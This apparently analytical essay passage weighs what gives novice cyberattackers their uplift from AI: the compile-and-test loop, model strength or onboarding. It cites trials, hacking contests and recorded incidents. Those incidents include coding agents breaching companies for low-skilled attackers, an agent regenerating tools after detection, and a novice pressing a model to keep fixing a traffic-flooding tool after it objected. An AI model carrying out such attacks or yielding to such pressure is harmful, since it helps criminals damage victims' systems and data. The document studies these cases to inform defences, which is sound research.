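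Defenders of the loop can also point to a condition that Lukošiūtė and Swanda set in 2025. They wrote that agents often needed custom scaffolds and great skill to build, and that more attackers might adopt them if this stopped being an obstacle. It has stopped being one for many attackers. According to Martin, the NCSC attributes the fall in attackers' costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Hughes and colleagues published their findings about novices in March 2026, before this change, so those findings may already be out of date.

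The loop is also useful to attackers who have ready-made tools. Irregular argues that the user of a conventional attack framework has to understand it and adapt it to the target, while a language model can supply the knowledge the user lacks as they work. The tools would then be part of the reason the loop is valuable, since a model that can run and adjust existing code has less to write.

Even so, the recent attacks only moderately support the loop view. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent of these frameworks, so novices may not be behind the rise. The NCSC says that the attackers exploit familiar weaknesses and that basic good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. One of its examples is a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that AI can find in minutes. In such cases AI helps by searching persistently,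 which requires little code repair.

### What the disagreement is about

Much of the dispute with those who credit the model is about whether the loop adds help when the model stays the same, and whether it will keep doing so as models improve. AISI's results with larger budgets suggest that it will, but the models in those tests worked alone. A novice may interrupt a run too early or fail to notice that the agent has misunderstood the goal.

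People who think code isn't the bottleneck could accept all of this and still doubt that the help carries over to real targets. Evasion was the one ability in Irregular's comparison that barely improved, and GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. AISI says that its simulated networks have lacked active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alerts, and Thesis9 reports that no security team was watching Zero Energy either. These gaps matter less for attacks on organisations with no one watching. An agent that sets off alerts and would fail against a bank may still be able to break into a small firm with an exposed password.

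The sides also differ on where a safeguard could act. Ordinary textbooks contain much of the material that helps beginners get started, so a developer that withheld it would mostly inconvenience students. If model strength matters most, developers can restrict access to their best models, but this would help only for a limited time. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models trailed the leading ones by 6 to 10 months. AISI has since found a narrower gap, though it cautions that open models may not repeat the most recent jumps. If money and infrastructure are the main constraints, the most useful measures may have nothing to do with AI, as the drop in phishing after the free domain service closed suggests.

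The compile-and-test loop may be the best place to intervene even if it provides only a modest share of the help. The loop takes many rounds and leaves a long record with the company that runs the model, which gives that company more to judge than a single question would. But an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no such record.

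## What experiments with novices and agents show

RAND has run two studies on the same security challenges. Novices using chatbots mostly failed in the first, and a coding agent solved every challenge in the second. The agent ran its own code, unlike the chatbots, but several other things also changed between the studies. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence for the compile-and-test loop than it seems.

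### Novices with the AI of 2025

Aguirre and colleagues ran a randomised trial from September 2025 to January 2026. Its 157 participants worked through three attack chains, each a series of questions that follows a simulated attack from start to finish. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

AI had little measurable effect on whether participants finished. Almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without it, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technically trained participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and the technical group was 1.4 times faster, but this difference could also be due to chance.

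A trial of this size can easily miss a useful effect. Suppose novices made up half the participants, and 20% of novices without AI finished the easiest chain, compared with 38% of novices with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would then run from about −2 to 38 points, which includes both no benefit and a very large one.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as onboarding. This counts against the view that compile-and-test loops provide most of the help. If they did, we would expect AI to help at least as much with later questions, when there is more code to go wrong.

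However, the same pattern can appear when AI helps equally throughout. Suppose that people can answer each question 30% of the time without AI and 40% of the time with it, and must answer one question before they can attempt the next. The gap between people with and without AI is then 10 percentage points on the first question, 7 on the second, 4 on the third and 2 on the fourth, because fewer people reach each later question. The later questions may also have been too hard for 2025 models, in which case even repeated repair would not have improved the results there.

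Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The refusals made them less efficient. The trial tested chatbots with their safeguards on, so novices might have gained more from a model that never refused.

Che and colleagues found clearer signs of uplift with fewer people. Their 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, and those with AI-generated code got 0.88 of a step further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). The group with code was ahead on seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference, that group would be ahead on seven or more tasks about 4% of the time.

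A second analysis, which compared the groups task by task, was less conclusive. A randomly chosen person with code would beat a randomly chosen person without it an estimated 59% of the time (confidence interval 46% to 72%), where 50% would mean no difference. With only eight tasks, the analysis was unlikely to detect a modest effect.

It is not clear how much of this help involved a loop. The study's abstract calls the participants "code-assisted" but does not specify whether they could take failing code back to a model. It describes the subject as the effect of model-generated code, which suggests that participants received code and had to make it work themselves. If so, the 0.88 of a step measures the help from single responses. If they could take failing code back to the model, the figure combines the help from single responses with the help from that loop. The study did not compare the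 two in either case.

Among people who worked both with and without the code, the weaker performers benefited most. Those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. We would expect this if AI replaces skills that novices lack, but some of the gain may be a statistical artefact. People who do badly once tend to do better the next time even if nothing has changed, because part of the first result was bad luck.

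*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* reports a study of one person, a computer science student who was also one of the paper's two authors. She used an agent to attempt five challenges from a national competition and solved four. She had found such contests intimidating and hadn't known "how and where to start". The agent gave her an overview of possible approaches and broke each problem into small steps, which she considered its main benefit.

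The agent also sped up the student's attempts without making them good. Her time per attempt was shorter than average on every challenge, but one challenge took her 19 attempts and seven hours, while people who had tried it without this agent reported averages of about four attempts and under two hours. She gave up on another after 20 attempts and ten hours, though the one expert in the comparison group had solved it on the first attempt. The comparison relies on what 29 volunteers remembered. The agent used Claude models from 2024 and early 2025, and one using current models would do better.

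### The same challenges with a coding agent

In the second RAND study, published in June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges from the trial to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The models solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in fees. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they had to step in only occasionally, when a process hung.

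| | Trial | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Who ran the code | The participant | The agent |
| Who gave the instructions | Novices and technically trained participants | RAND's researchers |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Comparison group | People without AI | None |

Any of the first three rows could explain much of the improvement. The newer models might have done nearly as well through a chat window with a novice running the code, and the older ones might have done much better inside Claude Code. The researchers used simple prompts, but they could recognise when a process had hung, whereas a novice might have kept waiting.

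The chat group in the trial could also run a compile-and-test loop by hand. Even if the two studies had been otherwise identical, comparing them would show the difference between a loop run by a person and one run by an agent, not the value of having a loop.

The re-test also showed that the models could solve each challenge, but it didn't measure how often they would succeed over many runs. Sperisen and colleagues noticed that one model used progress a different model had left on the target, which saved it time and money. At least some of the times and costs may therefore be lower than they would be from a fresh start.

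The total change was still substantial. Within about half a year, people who could install a program and type a request could solve challenges that nearly everyone in the trial had failed. The total matters for judging how dangerous novices have become, but the choice of safeguards depends on which change was responsible.

Data on two missing combinations would help answer this: novices chatting with Opus 4.6, and Claude Code running Opus 4.1. A university contest comes close to the second.

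### The same models in chat and as agents

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied a 24-hour contest with 17 newly written challenges. Forty-one participants had a chat assistant that offered three Claude models. The researchers also ran those models as agents on the same challenges, using four scaffolds.

The best agent scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost roughly $95. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,600 and would have come third. Since people and agents had the same models, this suggests an agent can get more out of a model than most people can by chatting with it.

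The comparison is imperfect, though. Fewer than half of the 95 contestants were in the study, so many of the people the agents beat may not have used the assistant. The agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, with a larger budget each time. The assistant also had some tools and a reference library, so it was more than a plain chatbot.

The results for the agents themselves are easier to interpret, because Tang and colleagues tried every model in every scaffold.

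| Challenges solved, out of 17 | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench agent | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Proprietary security agent | 3 | 10 | 12 |

All 12 combinations ran a loop, so the table can't show how much a loop helps. It does show how much the effects of the model and the scaffold depend on each other. The strongest combination solved 11 more challenges than the weakest. Whether we change the model or the scaffold first, the first change adds 2 challenges and the second adds 9. So dividing the credit between them is as hard here as it was in the earlier example with invented numbers.

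Tang and colleagues attribute the differences between scaffolds mainly to planning and tools. The two better agents could install what they needed and type commands directly, while the other two had fixed or restricted sets of tools. But a good scaffold made little difference with the weakest model.

The chat logs show how people run a loop by hand. Before the contest, 80% of participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error. In practice, participants mostly pasted in a whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". When the assistant suggested a command, they usually ran it straight away and returned the output, with a median gap of 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and thought these users were essentially an interface between the AI and the computer.

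An agent could replace a person who does only this, and would be faster. But some participants did more. Those with more experience using AI for security succeeded at 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for those with little. The best teams told the assistant what they suspected and which results seemed odd. Less skilled users gave it too little context and then kept trying an approach that could not work, as the autonomous agents sometimes did too.

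Some of the weakest teams gave up on feedback and kept submitting the same challenge, hoping for a better answer. This succeeded 13% of the time, about half the overall rate for people with little AI experience. The figure probably understates how well resubmitting works, since people resubmit the problems they are already stuck on.

One participant with no experience in any of the contest's subjects did much better than most such beginners by asking the assistant to explain things, then using the answers to give it new tasks. This participant's main difficulty had been not knowing what to ask. That is an onboarding problem, but solving it also took many rounds of conversation, so help with onboarding and help from iteration may be hard to separate even in a transcript.

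Here too, inexperienced users received most of the refusals. People with little experience of using AI made up just over half of the participants, but their logs contained 91% of the errors that safeguards caused.

Skilled people could still improve on the best agent. After the contest, the agent's developers returned to the five challenges it had failed and let a person help it occasionally. They solved two more, which would have put the agent in first place. On one, the agent had used up its budget trying to launch a program that needed a display on a machine without one. A person with relevant experience told it to examine the program without running it. A novice could have seen that the agent was stuck, but probably wouldn't have known what to suggest. The developers also knew which challenges the agent had failed and got extra attempts at them, so the gain isn't entirely due to human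 skill.

### Whether agents help weaker teams more

Tang and colleagues had few participants at each skill level. Hack The Box's much larger three-day contest in November 2025 seems to offer better evidence on whether weaker teams gain more from AI. Accounts of the contest give different numbers of teams because they count different stages, and Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* lists all the counts.

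| | Human-only teams | Teams with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 1,337 | 156 |
| Attempted at least one challenge | 958 | 120 |
| Solved at least one challenge | 441 | 87 |

The company based its analysis on the middle row, whose counts add up to the 1,078 teams in its press release. Among teams that attempted at least one challenge, about 73% of those with agents solved one or more, compared with 46% of those without. Among teams that solved at least one, those with agents solved 27% of the challenges, and those without solved 16%.

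Hack The Box's headline figure is larger. For each challenge, the company calculated how many times more often teams with agents solved it than teams without them, then averaged these ratios. The average was 3.2 across all active teams, but only 1.69 among the top 5% of each kind. The company concludes that AI helps lower-ranked teams the most.

So weaker teams did not solve fewer challenges with agents, but they were 12.5% slower, according to Hack The Box. The overall effect on speed is unclear. In Hack The Box's report, teams with agents were 43% faster across everyone who solved a challenge, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average. The report uses median times, and a few very slow teams can raise an average without moving the median, which might explain the difference.

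The contest is still weak evidence about novices. Teams chose whether to use agents, and those that could set one up may already have been more skilled or more motivated. "Lower-ranked" describes a team's result in the contest, which AI had already affected, rather than its prior skill. The ratio also has to shrink among the best teams, because one human team solved all 36 challenges and no team could score higher. Hack The Box sells security training and recommends that companies train their staff to work with agents.

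Comparing one year's contest with the next wouldn't solve these problems, because the challenges, the teams and their tools all changed between 2025 and 2026. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports later data from the company showing that 15 teams cleared every challenge in 2026, compared with three in 2025.

### More or less software around one model

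Another way to look for the loop's effect is to keep the same model and change only the software around it. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic did this with six older models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. Without extra software, no model completed an attack on any network, and only one stole even a single file. With a toolkit that turned their general instructions into exact commands, the models fully compromised five of the networks and partly compromised four more.

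The networks had no active defences. The unaided models could evidently act on them, since one model stole a file, but they lacked a reliable way to turn a plan into working commands. The toolkit supplied this, and its designers had built some of its tools with these scenarios in mind. The improvement is therefore better evidence that expertise built into a scaffold helps than that the compile-and-test loop does. A novice who downloads such a scaffold borrows that expertise, as script kiddies have always done with other people's tools.

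Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports a similar contrast with newer models. The consulting firm gave 18 models control of a computer from which to attack a company-style network. Each model issued one command at a time, with no other software to help it. Claude Mythos scored highest on the firm's index, with 80, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13. The firm then put Sonnet 5 in an attack harness and found that it rivalled Mythos.

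The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes this as a gap of 67 points that software closed. That is more precise than Booz Allen's own finding, which gives no score for Sonnet 5 with the harness. The firm sells cyber defence and released a product for disrupting autonomous attacks along with the index, so it benefits if people find the result alarming.

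The models without a harness already had a loop, since they could issue a command, see what happened and choose the next. The harness added tools and memory, and helped the model recover from failures and stay on task. Sonnet 5 succeeded with these additions but not with the basic loop alone. Even at face value, then, the result measures the effect of the additions rather than the value of the loop itself.

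Stronger models soon needed the extra software (the harness) less. By late October 2026, Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) listed three models that had reached the top level without it. The best of them, Claude Opus 5, took full control of the test network on every attempt, whether or not it started with a stolen password. This supports the view that the help comes from the model's strength, at least for people who can use the strongest models. Booz Allen describes its network as defended, but it used intrusion sensors to verify what the models did, and sensors that record an intruder are a much weaker obstacle than a defender who removes one.

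In one test, handing the compile-and-test loop to an agent may even have done harm. In 2025, researchers at the security company Forescout tested chat models on four tasks. For the two that involved building an attack, the researchers carried out the models' instructions themselves. In 2026, they gave the same tasks to newer models running as agents. Four of the eight models completed the easier attack task by themselves, and two completed the harder one.

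Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed at the harder task, which the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had completed with a researcher at the keyboard. Forescout thinks the researcher had kept small mistakes from derailing the work. Working alone, Gemini 3 Pro sometimes made a trivial error in a command, focused on fixing it and abandoned a sound plan. This is only one case, and the model changed along with the interface, but it shows that fixing every error isn't always the best use of a loop. Refusals also changed between the two years. OpenAI's newer model refused both attack tasks, which an earlier one had completed with a researcher's help.

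### An experiment that would separate the causes

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety research should measure how much AI increases people's ability to do harm. According to a review on PREreview, they propose experiments that compare people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Such an experiment would show whether an agent does better or worse with a novice than alone. It wouldn't show how much of a novice's help from AI comes from compile-and-test loops, because the group of people with AI combines every way a person might use a model.

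To test the loop, researchers would have to divide that group. They would assign novices at random to one of five conditions and use the same model in all but the first.

| Group | Who runs the code | What the model learns when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | The novice | No model |
| Single answers | The novice | Nothing |
| Chat | The novice | Whatever the novice pastes back |
| Agent that can edit files but not run code | The novice | Nothing |
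| Full agent | The agent | The complete error or output |

Comparing single answers with chat measures the value of a compile-and-test loop that a person runs, and comparing chat with the full agent measures the value of handing that loop to the agent. The agent that can't run code serves as a control, because the full agent also reads and edits files and may do better for that reason alone.

The groups should use the same model version, refusal settings and limit on how much text the model can process. Paskov and colleagues report that companies may update a model during a study, so researchers should use a fixed version where they can. The text limit matters because UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rose with the logarithm of the computing budget, with no sign of levelling off. Each tenfold increase in the budget adds roughly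 the same amount of progress, so an agent with a much larger budget than the chat group would look better even if its loop were no more useful.

The contest that Tang and colleagues studied suggests that participants' experience with AI also matters. Researchers could give everyone the same training beforehand, one of the remedies that Paskov and colleagues collected, but would also have to stop the internet-only group from secretly using a chatbot.

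The number of participants depends on which form of the claim the experiment has to test. Let I, S and L be the success rates with the internet only, with single answers and with a loop. The weak form requires only that L be greater than S. For the strong form, the loop has to add more than the single answers do:

L − S > S − I

which is the same as

L + I > 2S

S counts twice, so any error in measuring it also counts twice. In the earlier example with the stronger model, I was 20%, S was 40% and L was 80%. At those rates, researchers would need about 20 people per group to have an 80% chance of confirming the weak form at the usual 5% significance level. For the same chance of confirming the strong form, they would need about 250 per group, or 750 in all. Making the single-answer group about two and a half times as large as each of the others would reduce that total to roughly 620.

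That is a large study for this field. The median sample among the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees was 110. Counting the steps each person completes, as well as whether they finish, would give more information per person and reduce the number of people needed. But the experiment would then measure how far people get instead of whether they succeed, so it would support a slightly different claim.

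To test the rival views, the researchers would repeat the experiment with a weaker model and vary the targets. If model strength matters most, switching models should change the results far more than switching from single answers to a loop. If onboarding matters most, single answers should do nearly as well as chat, and most of the gain should come in the first steps.

All the targets should be in sealed practice networks, and half should have defenders who can notice an intruder and respond. If code was never the bottleneck, the full agent's lead should mostly disappear on the defended targets. Sperisen and colleagues warn that such tests cost much more to build and that the results depend on how good the defenders are, so every group would have to face the same defenders.

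Undefended targets may also be too easy by now. If the full agent always succeeds and novices with only the internet never do, the strong form is true whenever single answers succeed less than half the time. The experiment could still show whether they do, but it couldn't show whether one good loop is better than another, because both would always succeed.

Researchers should also record each person's progress after every exchange with the model. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (2026) tracked several models this way as they wrote ordinary business software, returning compiler errors to them for up to five rounds. GPT-5 solved 19% of the tasks at first, 53% after two rounds and 77% after five. Claude Sonnet 4 solved more at first (24%) but fewer by the end, so the first answers alone did not show which model would do better with feedback. A similar record for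 novices would show whether they gain most from the first answer or from later ones.

The single-answer group would be the hardest to manage, because people who see an error will want to ask about it and can describe it in their own words if the software stops them from pasting it. Researchers could allow any number of new questions but start each one in a fresh conversation and screen out questions about earlier failures. Some feedback would still get through and make single answers look more useful than they are, so researchers would underestimate the loop's share of the help.

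## What recorded attacks show

Without such an experiment, the best evidence on real attackers comes from attacks that investigators have reconstructed. But there is no comparison group, so nobody knows how the same person would have done without AI, or with only single responses from it. The cases also aren't a fair sample, because most come from AI companies, which choose what to publish, or from attackers who carelessly left their files where others could find them.

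The cases do differ in whether the attacker or an agent ran the loop.

### A ransomware seller who could not troubleshoot

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a seller in Britain who had used Claude to develop ransomware, software that locks a victim's files so that a criminal can demand payment to unlock them. The seller had advertised on criminal forums since at least January 2025, at prices from $400 to $1,200. Anthropic's investigators thought the seller could not build the more complex parts or troubleshoot problems without AI.

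This is close to what the loop view predicts. The ransomware became more advanced over several phases as the seller kept directing Claude, which a single response could not have achieved. The seller's work was also development rather than a live operation, since the customers would carry out the attacks.

The inference that the seller couldn't have managed alone is weak. Anthropic could see what the seller asked for, but people also ask for help with things they know how to do. The same report describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew Windows internals well and still relied heavily on Claude to write malware. Anthropic judged the seller's ransomware capable, but does not report how many people bought it or whether anyone used it successfully.

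Another case in the report offers better evidence that people with little skill can produce working software this way. North Korean operatives used Claude to get remote jobs at technology companies under false identities. They apparently couldn't write basic code or fix routine errors on their own, yet their work satisfied their employers, who had good reason to notice if it failed. About 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with doing a job they already had, so most of the help seems to have come after they were hired. But they were doing ordinary software development and, unlike an attacker, had colleagues who could give them clear tasks and review the results.

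### An attacker who could not debug

Six months later, Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, described an attacker who had plenty of AI-written code but could not fix it when it failed. Its report, *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, covers a campaign from 11 January to 18 February 2026 in which a Russian-speaking attacker, or perhaps a small group, got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Firewalls control the traffic entering and leaving a network, so they are a good place to start an intrusion. The attacker didn't need to exploit any flaw in these firewalls because their owners had left the login pages open to the internet with weak passwords and no second identity check.

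Amazon rated the attacker's technical skill as low to medium. Commercial AI models had written the attack plans and so many scripts that investigators would normally have suspected a well-resourced team. The attacker obtained the complete database of login details at several organisations. However, Amazon found that the attacker could not debug failed attempts or adapt when a network differed from the plan. The attacker largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated methods, and moved on from well-defended targets to easier ones.

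This supports the loop view less than it first appears to, because many of the failures had little to do with faulty code. The attacker did have many good answers, couldn't repair them, and got about as far as unrepaired answers would go. But the attacker's notes recorded that targets had installed security patches or closed the relevant connections, which fixing a script wouldn't undo. An expert might have found another way in, though that would take planning more than debugging.

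The successes also suggest that weak targets matter more than clever code. Trying common passwords on exposed login pages is an old technique. AI mainly let one person do it in dozens of countries at once, which added a lot of scale but little depth.

This attacker may have had an agent-run loop. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* reports that an independent researcher found an exposed server with more than 1,400 files, apparently from the same campaign. One was a settings file that allowed Claude to run several attack tools without asking for permission each time. The attacker's software also sent information from victims' networks to Claude and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, during live intrusions, and the models returned plans and priorities.

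Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* adds that one of the internet addresses Amazon had linked to the attacker was running an open-source platform for AI-driven security testing. Researchers at Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, also saw that address communicating with a Fortinet firewall, but they did not see how much of the campaign the platform had handled. The Hacker News (2026) went somewhat further than this data when it reported that the attacker had used the platform to carry out the attacks.

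The settings file shows what Claude had permission to do, not what it did, and the published accounts don't establish who ran the tools during the failed attempts. If Claude ran them, the case is evidence against the loop view, because the attacker had the loop and still got stuck. If the attacker ran them by hand, the case is weak evidence for that view.

### Agents that ran the whole loop

The clearest early case of an agent-run loop against live targets is also in Anthropic's report of August 2025. A criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month and threatened to publish it, in some cases demanding more than $500,000. Claude Code ran commands inside the victims' networks and made many of the decisions about how to proceed. When security software detected its tools, Claude Code produced new versions of them. However, the attacker had written down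 their preferred methods for Claude Code to follow, so they may have been fairly skilled.

A better candidate for a novice attacker appeared in June 2026. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, by the malware research group OALABS, draws on more than 1,000 recovered agent sessions. The attacker had installed Claude Code and Codex on somebody else's server and used it to launch further attacks. The server's owner noticed, copied the attacker's files and gave them to the researchers. The files documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

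Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes an attacker who mostly gave short, vague instructions. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, checked whether it had got in and collected the data. The attacker made elementary mistakes, such as asking Claude to edit a CV containing his real name. Claude estimated what the stolen data might be worth, but the logs contain no evidence that the attacker made money from it.

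| | Amazon's case | OALABS's case |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude and DeepSeek | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex |
| Who ran the code | The attacker's scripts, and possibly Claude | Almost always Claude |
| Usual way in | Weak passwords | Flaws in exposed software |
| Reported breaches | More than 600 firewalls | At least 14 companies |
| When an attempt failed | The attacker usually moved on | No overall figures |
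| Evidence of money made | None reported | None in the logs |

The contrast fits the loop view in one important respect. The attacker in Amazon's case could not get custom attack code working. The attacker in OALABS's case apparently couldn't have done so himself either, but the agent wrote the code and tested it against the target for him.

Other differences could explain this just as well. The accounts of Amazon's case don't specify which version of Claude was used by the attacker, who also used DeepSeek for part of the work. Both attackers were active in early 2026, so their models may have been similar in strength, but nobody has compared those models on the same targets. A company with an unpatched flaw may also be easier to break into than the well-defended networks where Amazon's attacker gave up.

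The investigators also had different evidence. OALABS could follow every command the agents ran, including repairs, while Amazon relied largely on the attacker's files and notes, where successful repairs are harder to see. We also can't compare success rates, because the published accounts don't say how many companies the attacker OALABS studied tried and failed to breach.

Still, the 14 breaches are good evidence for the weak form of the claim, at least for this attacker. He contributed little beyond vague instructions, so he could hardly have adapted code to 14 companies from single responses. The strong form depends on how well he would have done by pasting errors into a chatbot, which the logs don't show.

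This attacker had data from at least 14 companies and a list of ways to make money from it, but there is no clear evidence that he profited. That gives some support to the view that code isn't what holds novices back. But he may have arranged a sale or received payment outside the coding agent, in which case the logs might not include it.

### Logs from attackers of different skill

In August 2026, Talos, Cisco's security-research division, reported on a larger collection of logs that attackers had left exposed by mistake. The attackers had used Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and the coding tool Cursor.

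Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill strongly affects what they can achieve with AI. Novices got programs that worked but did little, and they struggled to improve or update them. Skilled users built effective attack platforms and systems for finding unknown software flaws. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* summarised Talos' findings by reporting that novices had difficulty getting beyond making the tools for an attack.

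This counts somewhat against the view that compile-and-test loops give novices most of the help they get from AI. Most of these people were using coding agents, so if the loop supplied the skill that novices lack, we would expect it to narrow the gap between them and the experts. The individual cases suggest several reasons why it may not have.

One novice wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic until they stop working. The person seemed to understand little about programming but had a clear idea of the result. The model delivered a basic tool, and the novice then reported faults and asked for changes. As the real purpose became obvious, the model began to object, and the novice constantly struggled to persuade it to continue troubleshooting.

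This novice probably got most of the help before the objections started, though some of that early help came over several rounds of conversation. The later trouble also shows how much the novice depended on the model for repairs. By then, the novice seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send traffic, but could not fix the program that controlled them alone.

Another person ran a bulk-mail operation with tens of millions of records. Talos considered this person an experienced mail operator but a novice-to-intermediate programmer who left nearly all the building and repair to AI. A substantial share of the sessions was spent fixing problems that the AI's earlier changes had caused. The number of repairs in a log can therefore overstate how much the loop helped, since some repairs only returned the user to where they had been.

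The most serious fault in that operation was a broken signature that mail providers use to check who sent a message. It lasted for the whole recorded period, and a provider began to limit the mail. The system also sometimes produced implausibly good delivery figures, including a report that all 2,050 messages had arrived. A wrong number on a working dashboard produces no error message. The operator often caught such mistakes because they knew the email business, but a complete novice might have believed the figures.

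Poor code is good enough for some kinds of attack. A French-speaking attacker, whom Talos rated as a novice-to-intermediate programmer, used AI to build a system for collecting passwords and other secrets. Parts of it were mislabelled or did not work as advertised. The attacker collected data from 54 of the 9,180 machines on the target list, about 0.6%. A success rate that low would be useless against a chosen victim, but 54 machines may be enough for an attacker who doesn't care who the victims are.

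A very long loop can also fail. In two sessions for a Chinese-speaking operator, an agent carried out more than 4,200 actions. It found a way to watch recordings from live-camera services without an account, but later tried repeatedly to take over a server and failed. In another case, an agent working for a junior security tester tried about 1.9 million passwords against a website without finding one that worked. An agent can retry with little effort, but retrying doesn't help much if the approach is wrong or the target doesn't have the weakness the agent is trying to exploit.

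Talos's finding about skill is limited because the logs show what people achieved with AI, but not what they would have achieved without it. Suppose we rate attackers' tools out of 100. With AI, a novice's tool might go from 0 to 40, and an expert's from 60 to 90. The novice would have gained more from AI, even though the expert's tool would be more than twice as good.

Talos's skill ratings also aren't independent of the results, because Talos based them partly on the logs of people's work with AI. Someone whose project went badly was therefore more likely to look like a novice. Measuring how the same people performed before they used AI, as some of the experiments on novices did, would be more informative.

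### What 832 banned accounts did

Case studies can't show what is common. In the largest quantitative study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

| What attackers used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
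|---|---|
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Making files or code harder to recognise | 65% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 56% |
| Weakening a computer's defences | 55% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Lateral movement means going from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already entered. Only 54 accounts used Claude for it, while 574 used it to develop capabilities. On these figures, most of the attackers got help preparing their tools, where a compile-and-test loop works best, and few got help with this later part of a live operation.

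The study also found that 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code. Neither this figure nor the emphasis on malware development is strong evidence that novices get most of their AI help from compile-and-test loops. An account counts as developing capabilities whether Claude produced the code in one answer or after twenty failed tests. The 80% figure may also overstate the use of agents, because Guru and colleagues selected accounts for which they had enough detail to identify the methods, and a coding agent may leave more detail than a short chat does. Without knowing how many attackers were left out of the sample, we can't tell how many prefer agents.

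Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Attackers who used only the chat interface had scores statistically indistinguishable from those of attackers who used only agentic coding tools, and so did attackers who used only the API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. This result counts against the strong form of the claim.

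Agent users did not score detectably higher or lower than other users. If loops run by agents gave attackers most of their help, we would expect agent users to score higher, because the model would contribute more and they would probably have more impact. The interface therefore seems to matter less than what people ask the model to do. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

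Several features of the study weaken this result, starting with how accounts were selected. Suppose that chat users' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 60 and agent users' from 20 to 80, so that the averages are 30 and 50. If investigators study only accounts that score above 40, the averages become 50 and 60, and the difference falls from 20 points to 10. Guru and colleagues did not select accounts by score, and many in their sample scored low. But choosing accounts by the amount of evidence would have a similar effect if more worrying accounts tend to leave more evidence.

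The study also had few accounts that did not use Claude Code. There were at most about 166, split between chat, the API and combinations of the two, and the study does not give the size of each group. If scores typically vary by 15 points around the average, which is a guess, then comparing 80 chat users with 666 agent users would usually detect a difference of 5 points. With only 20 chat users, the difference would have to be nearly 10 points to be detected as reliably, which is about the size of the difference for lateral movement.

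All three groups also had access to a loop, since chat users could run one by hand and API users could build their own agents. So the comparison, like RAND's two studies, is evidence about whether it matters who runs the loop, but it doesn't measure how much having one helps.

The category "Claude Code" is also very broad, covering both someone who asks it for a script and someone who lets it attack a network for hours. The only account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to a state-sponsored espionage campaign from 2025, whose operators had built a scaffold that let Claude Code carry out many stages of an attack by itself. They used 30 of the catalogued techniques, but several low-risk attackers used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in risk to how the campaign linked the steps together, which the catalogue has no category for.

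Finally, the score measures how concerned a defender should be, not whether an attack succeeded. Because the parts are added, an account can score highly for a working piece of malware that nobody has used. Adding them could also hide a benefit of the loop. The following invented scores show how:

| | Threat profile | Model's contribution | Impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert using chat | 25 | 8 | 14 | 47 |
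| Novice using an agent | 8 | 25 | 14 | 47 |

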